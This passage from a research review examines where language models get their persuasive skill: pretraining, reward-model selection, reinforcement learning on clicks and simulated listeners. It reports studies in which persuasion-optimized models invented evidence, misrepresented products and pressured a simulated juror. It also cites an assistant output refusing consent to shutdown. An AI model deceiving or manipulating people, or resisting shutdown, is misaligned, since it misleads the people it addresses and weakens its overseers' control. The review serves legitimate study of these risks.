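points. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9. The next 2.9 points then require another tenfold increase, so the returns diminish quickly. The curve that fitted the data best flattens even sooner. When the researchers extended it, a model with 3 trillion parameters came out less than one point ahead of a model with 300 billion. Some small models also did better than their size would suggest. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, and no model significantly beat the human writers.

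To find out why size helped, the researchers scored each message on what they called task completion, giving one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 then scored the whole set, agreeing with the human scores 96% of the time. The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 points or less were not persuasive at all. Persuasiveness rose steeply between averages of 2.5 and 3, and the two commercial models had perfect scores. Message length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, moral language and emotional language did not reliably predict which models were persuasive. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant.

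The smallest model, Pythia-70M, wrote messages so incoherent that 2.17% of its readers (only eight people) dropped out of the survey, compared with 0.52% of participants overall.

The team's preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), concluded that model size seemed to help only to the extent that it improved task completion. The journal version is rightly more cautious and calls task completion a potential mediator, meaning a possible route by which size leads to persuasion. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and they could not randomly assign task completion to models, so the score may reflect some other ability that nobody measured.

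Task completion also combines general competence, meaning legibility and staying on topic, with arguing for an assigned side, which editorials and sales pages plausibly teach. A model trained only on encyclopedias might write clear prose about the electoral college without ever taking a position. It would score 2 and, by the researchers' estimate, persuade nobody. Anyone testing a filter should therefore report the three points separately.

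If these results hold, writing a short persuasive message mostly requires writing coherently for the right side. That favors the strong reading, on which any competent writer can persuade, and it suggests that a filter might achieve little as long as the model remained competent. But the experiment can't show whether a large model needs persuasive text, because every model in it had trained on ordinary web text, which includes advertising and opinion writing. The small models do show that persuasive text is not enough by itself, since Pythia-70M had presumably seen plenty of it.

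Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pilot to check whether their light fine-tuning was good enough. They fine-tuned three copies of the base model Llama-2-7B, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset, and compared them with Meta's own instruction-following version. The four models did not differ significantly in how much they persuaded the 2,325 participants. A modest amount of general fine-tuning therefore seems enough to bring out whatever persuasive skill a base model of this size has, although the pilot was too small to rule out fairly large differences.

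### Attitudes, ratings and automated scores

Experiments that measure attitude change are expensive, so researchers often ask readers how persuasive a message seems or have a program score it, but neither method is a reliable substitute.

Karinshak and colleagues asked people to rate vaccination messages by GPT-3 and by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The raters found GPT-3's messages more effective and their arguments stronger. However, the researchers had selected GPT-3's best messages beforehand, and ratings are an imperfect measure of persuasion. Bai and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that high ratings and attitude change often go together, but that raising a message's ratings doesn't necessarily change attitudes.

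Their own experiments also give some reason for doubt. In the studies of the smoking and assault weapons bans, they had 300 people each read five of the model's messages and choose the one most likely to persuade. Across the two studies, the chosen messages moved readers only 0.94 points more than randomly assigned ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). People can spot a message that misses the point, as Goldstein and colleagues did with two of GPT-3's, but they seem much worse at picking the best of several competent ones.

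Automated scores are even easier to get. Pauli and colleagues used their annotated pairs to train a model that compares two versions of a text and predicts, on a scale from −3 to 3, how much more persuasive one version's language is. They used it to show, for example, that giving Llama 3 a different persona changed how persuasive its language was, even when they asked only for a paraphrase. But the score is designed to measure style, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between emotional or moral language and persuasion. They argue that only experiments with real people can measure persuasiveness reliably.

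A filter would probably change style first, too. A model trained without advertisements might write with less urgency and fewer superlatives, and so get lower ratings and lower automated scores, yet change as many minds as a model trained with them. A claim that a filter had reduced persuasive skill would therefore need data on readers' attitudes. Automated checks are still useful during development, especially for task completion, where GPT-4 and people nearly always agreed.

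Even attitude measures are not interchangeable. Goldstein and colleagues reported a 19.1-point increase in the share of people who agreed with a claim, while Hackenburg and colleagues reported an average movement of 5.77 points along a scale. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-3 was three times as persuasive as the later models. None of these experiments recorded what people did afterward, so they also don't show whether a model's letter would raise money for a food bank.

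### How many readers a test needs

Suppose a researcher has two models that differ only in whether a filter removed persuasive text from their pretraining data. One group of people reads messages from the filtered model, another reads messages from the unfiltered one, and everyone then states an attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

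where σ is the standard deviation of people's attitudes and δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 25 points, detecting a difference of 1 point takes

n = 2 × 625 × 7.84 / 1 = 9,800

people per group. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes a quarter as many, or 2,450.

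If the unfiltered model's messages moved readers by 5.77 points and the filter removed half of that effect, about 1,200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. If the filter removed only a tenth, the researcher would need more than 29,000 per group. The comparison also needs a control group that reads nothing, because otherwise equal results could mean either that both models persuaded people or that neither did.

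The same formula shows why the Llama-2-7B pilot was inconclusive. If about 450 people read messages from each version, the pilot had 80% power only for differences of at least 4.7 points, and 4.7 points is most of an average model's effect. Adjusting for party and ideology, as in the main study, would lower this threshold somewhat.

A pre-test, which records participants' attitudes before they read the text, helps much more. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from what they already thought, and a pre-test lets the researcher subtract much of it. If answers before and after reading correlate at r, the pre-test multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 3,500 people per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 880. At 0.9, the numbers fall to about 1,900 and 470.

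Correlations that high are realistic when people answer the two sets of questions minutes apart. Bai and colleagues used a pre-test. The confidence interval from their third study, which had about 800 people per group, implies a standard deviation of only about 8.6 points after adjusting for the pre-test. At that level, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 1,200 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about attitudes only once, after the message.

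The number of messages matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effects of messages by the same model on the same issue varied with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. With 30 messages per model, as in their experiment, this variation alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.9 points. A researcher could then reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more, however many people took part. Models can write messages at almost no cost, so a researcher can solve this problem by giving every participant a different one.

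## Separating what pretraining teaches from what later training adds

In a conversation, every participant gets a different text anyway, because the model responds to what that person writes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used more than 91,000 conversations to compare what models gain from pretraining with what they gain afterward. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and it is the full account of the three experiments, with 19 models and 707 issues, that AISI summarized in *How do AI models persuade?*

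The 76,977 participants were all adults in the UK, although some people took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and everyone rated the statements again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and at least 36% of its effect in conversation remained a month later.

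### Pretraining compute and post-training

The researchers measured pretraining by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took. Their figures for the open models follow a standard approximation,

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Qwen1.5-0.5B has half a billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, or roughly 5,000 times as many.

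To hold later training constant, the researchers fine-tuned each open model on the same 100,000 general conversations, none chosen for persuasion. They label the resulting models "base", although these models have had some post-training.

Among these models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with 1.83 more points of attitude change. Including models that companies had post-trained lowered the figure to 1.59. Among those models alone it was 0.32, which could easily be due to chance, perhaps because companies post-train their models so differently. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and the researchers treat the two as differing only in post-training. They estimate that even 100 times the compute of the largest models of the time would add only 3.19 points.

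It would be easy to conclude that persuasive skill comes mostly from post-training. But that comparison is about how to improve a model that is already good. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama 3 405B had the same post-training, and for them the fitted line predicts a gap of

1.83 × log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 6.8 points

which is nearly twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. So pretraining still seems to account for a large part of the skill, even if post-training is now the cheaper way to increase it.

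The compute figure can't show which text mattered, though, because more compute can mean a larger model, more text, or both. The three smallest Qwen models all trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so if the larger of these persuade better, it is probably not because their training data contained more sales pages. None of the comparisons varied the share of persuasive text in the corpus.

### Choosing replies with a reward model

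In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making a small and a large Llama 3.1 model more persuasive. One was to fine-tune the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The other was to use a reward model, a separate model that scores text for some desired quality.

To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the participant's attitude would move. They used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew each participant's attitude before and after.

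They then used these predictions in new conversations. If a participant writes that the branch library costs too much to keep open, for example, the Llama model generates at least 12 possible replies. One might give the library's cost per household, another might describe a pensioner who reads there every day, and a third might concede the point. The reward model scores each as the next reply in this conversation, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one. After the participant answers, the Llama model generates another set.

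The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance, and combining the two produced no extra benefit. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, the reward model raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

This method never changed the Llama model's parameters. The better replies were already among the ones it could write, and it had lacked a way to tell which of its drafts would work. If the drafts' effects are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best-scoring of k drafts gains about

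ρ × σ × mₖ

where σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and those effects, and mₖ is the average highest value in k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 drafts, mₖ is about 1.63. If σ is 1 point and ρ is 0.3, the gain is about half a point per turn. If the drafts are all nearly alike, σ is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can't help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as the reason why their reward model added only 0.63 points to commercial models, which may give more consistent replies.

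It is less clear why imitation did so little. The Llama models may already have been able to write dialogues like these, or many of the 9,000 dialogues may not have been especially good. How far someone's attitude moves depends partly on the person, so selecting the conversations with the most movement also selects people who were easy to persuade. The reward model trained on a much broader set of conversations, so it had a better chance to learn what set the successful ones apart.

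### Facts, stories and calls to action

The experiments also give some indirect evidence about which kinds of pretraining text matter. In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can". Others were instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing. The prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, beating the basic one by 2.29 points. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, while the prompts to appeal to moral values and to draw out the listener's views did worse than the basic one.

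Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density, and checked its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of attitude change. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

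This suggests that a model learns much of what it needs to persuade from informative text. For example, it can learn from news reports, council minutes and encyclopedias what a library costs, how many people use it and what happened in towns that closed theirs. Filtering out advertisements would leave nearly all of that information in the corpus. Techniques more typical of fundraising letters and speeches, such as stories and moral appeals, helped less, at least when a model used them.

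The number of claims doesn't explain everything, however. In the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The rest must have come from other things, such as which facts the model used and when it used them. Writers of editorials and grant proposals choose the facts that help their side and leave out the others, so a model may well learn to do this from persuasive text. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts, and prompting a model for facts probably changes its tone and structure too.

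The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to supply facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. In the conditions the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models moved people by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

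The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When told to use made-up information, Llama 3.1 405B made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models make false claims because they have to keep producing facts and run short of true ones. So persuasive skill may depend more on having learned how informative text sounds than on having learned the facts themselves.

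Results from newer models weaken the case for informative text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Half of the conversations used Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt to supply facts, and the other half used a plain request to persuade.

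Overall, the prompt to supply facts had no advantage. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by only 11.0 with the facts prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did about 3 points better with the facts prompt, but those differences are small relative to their margins of error. The facts prompt may have had no advantage partly because Americans have argued about both issues for years, so fewer facts were new to participants. Hackenburg and colleagues used hundreds of issues, many of them presumably less familiar.

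Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with attitude change. Calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition or phone their representative, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 with the plain prompt used them far more than the other models did. Requests like "Please give before Friday" are much more common in campaign emails and sales pages than in encyclopedias, which would suggest that persuasive text is a source of the skill. However, a chatbot may suggest a petition only after the person has started to agree. The researchers warn that they did not assign the strategies at random, so these figures do not show what caused people to change their minds.

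### A study in which imitation helped

A smaller experiment seems to contradict the result on imitation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 US participants texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and recorded their attitudes before and after each text. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts by Llama 3.1 8B at successive stages of its training.

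The researchers started with a version of Llama already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. Next they fine-tuned it on claims paired with arguments for them, from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. Finally they used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Each pair consisted of two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings more.

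The model that had trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than the one that had trained only on conspiracy pages. The researchers report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of people's scores:

d = (0.178 − 0.103) / 0.254 ≈ 0.30

By the usual conventions, that is a small to moderate effect. Preference optimization added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

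| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | A conversation | Ten fixed texts |
| Model before imitation | Llama 3.1 after general chat training | Llama 3.1 8B after training on conspiracy pages |
| What the model imitated | About 9,000 successful dialogues | Written arguments for claims |
| Gain from imitation | 0.26 points, could be chance | d = 0.30 |
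| How outcomes came in | A reward model chose among drafts | Preference optimization on pairs of arguments |
| Gain from outcomes | 2.32 points | d = 0.03, could be chance |

The results on imitation probably conflict mostly because the models started from different points. The Llama models in the *Science* study could already hold a conversation and argue for an assigned side. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained to turn a title into a conspiracy page, which prepared it poorly for arguing about the penny. Fine-tuning it on arguments may mainly have made it better at completing the task. No group read texts by the original Llama model, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning made the model more persuasive than it was before it was trained on the conspiracy pages.

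The format may have mattered too. The persuasiveness of a fixed text depends on how its argument is put together, which a model can learn directly from example arguments. In a conversation, the model also has to respond to objections that its examples may not contain.

The results on outcomes conflict even less, because the methods had little in common. The reward model in the *Science* study scored new drafts at every turn, based on the participant's latest message. The preference optimization used arguments from the same dataset the model had already trained on ten times, so there may have been little left to learn, as Dalmiere and colleagues suggest. That experiment was also small, with about 175 people in each of the two groups. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so preference optimization may still have helped nearly as much as imitation did.

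Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts, though personalized, did no better than the neutral ones. In the *Science* study, a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. Either GPT-4 did unusually badly here or the experiment missed effects that others have found. The researchers also did not preregister the experiment.

### Copying text and learning from its effect

Imitation uses the same exercise as pretraining, so it too ignores whether a text persuaded anyone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts itself, receives a score for each, and adjusts its parameters to increase the average score. In the simplest version, the adjustment after writing a text y is proportional to

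(r(y) − r̄) × ∇ ln p(y)

where r(y) is the score of the text, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ ln p(y) is the direction that makes the text more likely. Imitation uses only the last part. With the money raised as the score, a model that writes fundraising letters becomes more likely to write ones like those that did well and less likely to write ones like those that failed.

Web pages rarely record how well they worked, so a model could train on millions of sales pages without any data on which ones sold anything. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. From 180 million tweets by company accounts, they assembled 1.57 million pairs for their benchmark, PersuasionBench. Most pairs contain two similar tweets that the same account posted within 45 days of each other, one of which received clearly more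 likes.

Singh and colleagues asked GPT-4 which tweet in a pair had done better. It was right 53% of the time, or 56% after seeing ten examples, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 could write a good marketing tweet, but it had learned very little about which ones people like. A much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, got about 80% right after fine-tuning on tweets and their likes. People may not be much better than GPT-4 at predicting which messages will do well. Marketers at a large company spent more than $10 million on over 1,000 advertisements, and the researchers found no significant correlation between how much was spent on an advertisement and how well it did.

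The researchers also trained the small model to rewrite the weaker tweet of a pair as the stronger one. This is still imitation, but likes determine which tweet the model copies. When its rewrites were compared with those of other models, the small model had an Elo rating of 1,299 and GPT-4 had 1,213, so the small model should win about 62% of the time against GPT-4. But the judge was another 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of data, including the test tweets, and this similar training may have led it to favor the small model's rewrites. Likes are also weak evidence that a tweet changed anyone's mind.

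*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a similar mix of imitation and outcomes. Models wrote two sales pitches for each product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. When real people compared pitches from that version of the Llama model with pitches from the model without this training, they preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

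The best direct comparison of training by imitation and training by reward comes from Meta's tool for suggesting new wordings of Facebook ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Llama 2 trained to imitate a curated set of ad rewrites. They then trained it further on click-through rates, the share of people shown an ad who click on it, and called the new model AdLlama.

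First they needed a reward model. Advertisers often run several texts with the same image and the same target audience, so differences in clicks should come mostly from the wording. The researchers used such pairs to train a model that gives each text a score r, where the probability that text A gets the higher click-through rate is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The researchers then had AdLlama write ads, scored them with the reward model and updated AdLlama's parameters to raise the scores. They subtracted a penalty for long texts and another for drifting too far from the imitation model, which helps to stop a model from producing odd texts that score well but don't work. Hackenburg and colleagues had used their reward model only to choose among drafts, whereas this training changed how AdLlama writes.

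Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model for ten weeks in early 2024. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (about 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.03). The gain is modest, but it comes on top of what the model had already learned from imitation. Some of it may be indirect, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Facebook more to choose from when it selected the versions that performed best. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal.

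Other researchers have trained models on clicks. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the goal as improving on the click-through rate of an ad written by a person.

### Training against simulated listeners

Few researchers have Facebook's data, so most use another language model as the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) based its training on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a listener by choosing what information to reveal. Cheng and You rewarded a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model for moving a simulated listener along a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". After training, its average effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

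The trained model also did better with two kinds of listener it had not trained against, so it had learned more than one listener's quirks. But it remained far behind the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which moved the original listener by 1.27 points without this training. Both small and large models relied most on evidence, credibility and describing the impact of a decision. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) extends this approach by rewarding the model after every turn for the change in a simulated listener's beliefs. Rewarding every turn worked better than giving a single reward at the end.

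A model trained with simulated listeners can also learn things that might not work on people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a model invented evidence. A simulated juror started with a 10% belief in conviction, and only raising that belief earned a substantial reward.

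After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B raised the juror's belief by 86 percentage points on average, up from 37 before training. It went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. It also began to pressure the juror directly, for example by urging it to update its belief. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressuring the juror were among the strategies most closely associated with success, although Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief.

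People may react differently from simulated listeners. In the *Science* study, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and a real juror might well resent being told what to believe. Gains with simulated listeners therefore show that a reward can change how a model argues, but they are weak evidence that the model has become better at persuading people.

### The pretraining that all these models share

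Every model in these experiments, like those in the earlier experiment on single messages, had been pretrained on persuasive text. The results therefore can't show what later training would add to a model pretrained without it.

Imitating 9,000 successful dialogues may have done little because the Llama models could already argue well. If so, the same dialogues might help a filtered model much more, which matters for how easily it could relearn persuasion. The reward model's success also depended on drafts that the Llama models could already write. If a filtered model never drafted a good argument for keeping the library open, the reward model would have no good draft to choose. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem at the start, because it can only reward texts that the model writes at least occasionally.

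Researchers could separate the two sources by repeating Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment on two versions of the same model, one of them pretrained without persuasive text. If this filtered model did much worse after general chat training but caught up once a reward model chose among its draft replies, it could already write persuasive arguments but rarely did so unprompted. If it still lagged behind, the persuasive text had probably taught the unfiltered model something that choosing among drafts could not replace.

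## Testing whether the skill comes from persuasive text

Theories about where persuasive skill comes from predict different results for such a filtered model, and some existing evidence is relevant to which one is right.

### Three hypotheses

The persuasive-text hypothesis is that a model learns to persuade mainly from text written to persuade, such as fundraising letters, editorials and product pages. If a developer removes this text from the pretraining data, the model should become much less persuasive, even if it still writes other kinds of text well.

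Under the assembly hypothesis, a model persuades by combining the general abilities of building an argument, recalling facts and estimating what a reader knows and wants. It can also learn these abilities from textbooks, court rulings and novels, so the hypothesis predicts that removing persuasive text from the pretraining data would barely reduce its persuasive skill.

According to the feedback hypothesis, pretraining gives a model only the means to persuade, and the model becomes persuasive when later training rewards it for texts that persuaded people. If so, filtered and unfiltered base models should differ little in persuasive skill, because neither has had the training that would make it persuade well.

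The assembly and feedback hypotheses both predict a small gap between the two base models, but they differ on how persuasive those models are before any feedback. The evidence is against a strict version of the feedback hypothesis. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, the base model davinci was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda without any feedback. A milder version, in which the base model is already competent at persuasion and feedback makes it very good, fits the gains from reward models in political conversations and Facebook ads.

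Each hypothesis may also be true of a different part of the skill. A model could learn when to ask for the $30 from fundraising letters, and how to explain what $30 buys from almost any text. The fine-tuning experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues suggests that persuasive text can teach some of the skill, but it doesn't settle whether other text can teach it as well.

### The argument from next-token prediction

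The case that a base model must learn to persuade goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every kind of page in its corpus, including fundraising letters.
2. What comes next in a letter depends on what the writer wants, who the readers are and which moves the writer has already made.
3. A model that keeps track of these things will predict letters better than one that doesn't, so enough training will produce a model that does.
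4. When the model writes a letter by picking likely tokens, it uses what it has learned about aims, readers and moves.
5. Letters written this way persuade people.

A small calculation shows why the early steps are plausible. Suppose a page has just described Ruth and her two boys. It could be an appeal or a news report. At this point, "Please" comes next in 30% of appeals, say, and in 1% of news reports. The best prediction weights the two by how likely each kind of page is:

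p("Please") = p(appeal) × 0.30 + p(report) × 0.01

If the model infers from the letterhead and "Dear neighbor" that the page is 90% likely to be an appeal, it gives "Please" a probability of 0.271. A model that ignores these clues and assumes that 10% of such pages are appeals gives it 0.039. When "Please" comes next, their losses are 1.3 and 3.2. Recognizing the writer's aim therefore lowers the loss on that token by almost 2, and a corpus contains many letters.

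In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. People's beliefs and desires shape what they intend to communicate, and therefore what they write. A model is trained only on the text, but inferring something about the author helps it predict the rest.

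Andreas invented an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without author labels. When the network was halfway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one kind of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that kind of author's beliefs.

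The same thing happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit inside the model still came to track whether a review was favorable, and its value predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

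This is good evidence that a model can learn from prediction to recognize an author's aim and write accordingly, but weaker evidence that it can learn strategy. Whether a review is favorable is close to the simplest thing one can know about its author, and Andreas stresses that the experiments cover only narrow slices of belief and intention. He also doubts that a model doing a fixed amount of computation per token can plan toward a goal as a search algorithm would. A fundraising letter may not require much planning, since its moves come in a customary order, but persuading a skeptical neighbor to support the library probably requires more.

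### Typical text and effective text

The last step of the argument, from writing like a fundraiser to persuading people, has a different problem. A perfect predictor would write letters in the same proportions as they occur in the corpus. If r(y) is the money that a letter y raises, then

average r(y) over the model's letters = average r(y) over the corpus's letters

so the model would raise exactly as much as the typical fundraiser, duds included. Better prediction brings a model closer to this average and gives it no reason to go beyond it.

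The average may still be good enough. Real propaganda persuaded many of Goldstein and colleagues' readers, and a perfect imitation would have done the same. Organizations also tend to reuse letters that worked, so the letters on the web are probably somewhat better than the average letter ever drafted. A prompt can also help if it points the model toward better authors. In a test of common misconceptions that Andreas discusses, models gave true answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

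But a model can favor effective letters over merely professional ones only if something in its corpus distinguishes them. In symbols, what a fundraiser would like is

p(y | it worked) = p(y) × p(it worked | y) / p(it worked)

and ordinary pretraining teaches p(y), the likelihood of the letter. To learn p(it worked | y), a model needs pages that contain both an attempt and its result.

Most pages don't show whether an attempt to persuade someone worked, but some do. On the forum ChangeMyView, people award a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind. Trial transcripts end in verdicts. Marketers publish posts about which of two subject lines brought in more donations. In novels, characters often try to persuade each other, and the reader learns whether they succeed, though the outcomes are invented. A filter aimed at ads and editorials would leave most of these pages in the corpus.

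Models seem to have learned rather little from them, however, judging by GPT-4's near-chance guesses about which marketing tweets did better.

The argument from prediction also has a more basic limit. It assumes a corpus that contains fundraising letters, so it supports only the weak reading of the claim, that a model learns to persuade from the web as it stands. Removing the letters also removes any gain from predicting them, so the strong reading requires that other text teach the same habits. This is somewhat plausible, because what a teacher writes next depends on what the pupils know, and what a lawyer asks next depends on the jury. But the persuasive-text and assembly hypotheses disagree about exactly this point, whether a model that had learned about readers from lessons and trials could write a good appeal for money.

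### Tracing output back to training text

A researcher could find out which pages a skill comes from by removing one page at a time, retraining the model and comparing the results, but this would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each page.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to some text, such as a paragraph urging the council to keep the branch library open. The influence of a training page z on that paragraph is

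I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the direction that raises the loss on page z fastest, so training on the page pushes the parameters the opposite way. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It is large in directions where moving the parameters would quickly raise that loss, so multiplying by its inverse weakens the push in those directions. The first term, ∇f(θ), measures how much the library paragraph's log-probability changes as the parameters move. In a corpus of N pages, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes f by about −I(z)/N.

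For a model with one parameter, the terms might be ∇f = 3, H = 4 and ∇L = −2. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Because it is positive, the page makes the library paragraph more likely. A real model has billions of parameters, so researchers can only approximate the inverse of H.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters to the training passages that most influenced them. Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models weren't simply reciting a few of them. The kind of passage also changed with model size. One output was an AI assistant's reply that it enjoyed living and did not consent to being shut down, which is close to a plea. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages, including one about bishops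 in colonial America, merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. In the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer wants its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

A filter that removes ads and opinion would have kept both passages, which is some evidence for the assembly hypothesis. But Grosse and colleagues also concluded that this kind of role-playing comes mainly from examples or descriptions of similar behavior, which seems closer to the persuasive-text hypothesis. The two conclusions are compatible if fiction contains enough pleading to imitate.

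Grosse and colleagues also found that a training passage had almost no influence unless its phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the output. This order matters for pages that record results. In a ChangeMyView thread, the delta comes after the argument, so the thread mostly trains a model to judge arguments already written. A marketer's post that opens with "This email doubled our donations" and then prints the email might do more to teach a model to write such an email.

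*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple math problems. The researchers scored 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The 500 most influential passages included one that stated the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For math problems, the most influential passages almost never stated the answer but showed how to do that kind of problem, for example by giving the formula or code for the slope of a line. A passage that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others.

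Persuading someone is surely more like calculating a slope than remembering the height of Everest, but a model may still need persuasive text to learn how to do it. A passage that helped with slopes generally didn't help with other kinds of math problem, so the models seem to have learned each procedure from examples or explanations of that procedure. For fundraising, these would be fundraising letters and guides to writing them. A filter that removes ads and opinion might well keep the guides, because they are instructional text. Ruis and colleagues could score only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rarer and more influential passages.

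### Newer work on social and stylistic skills

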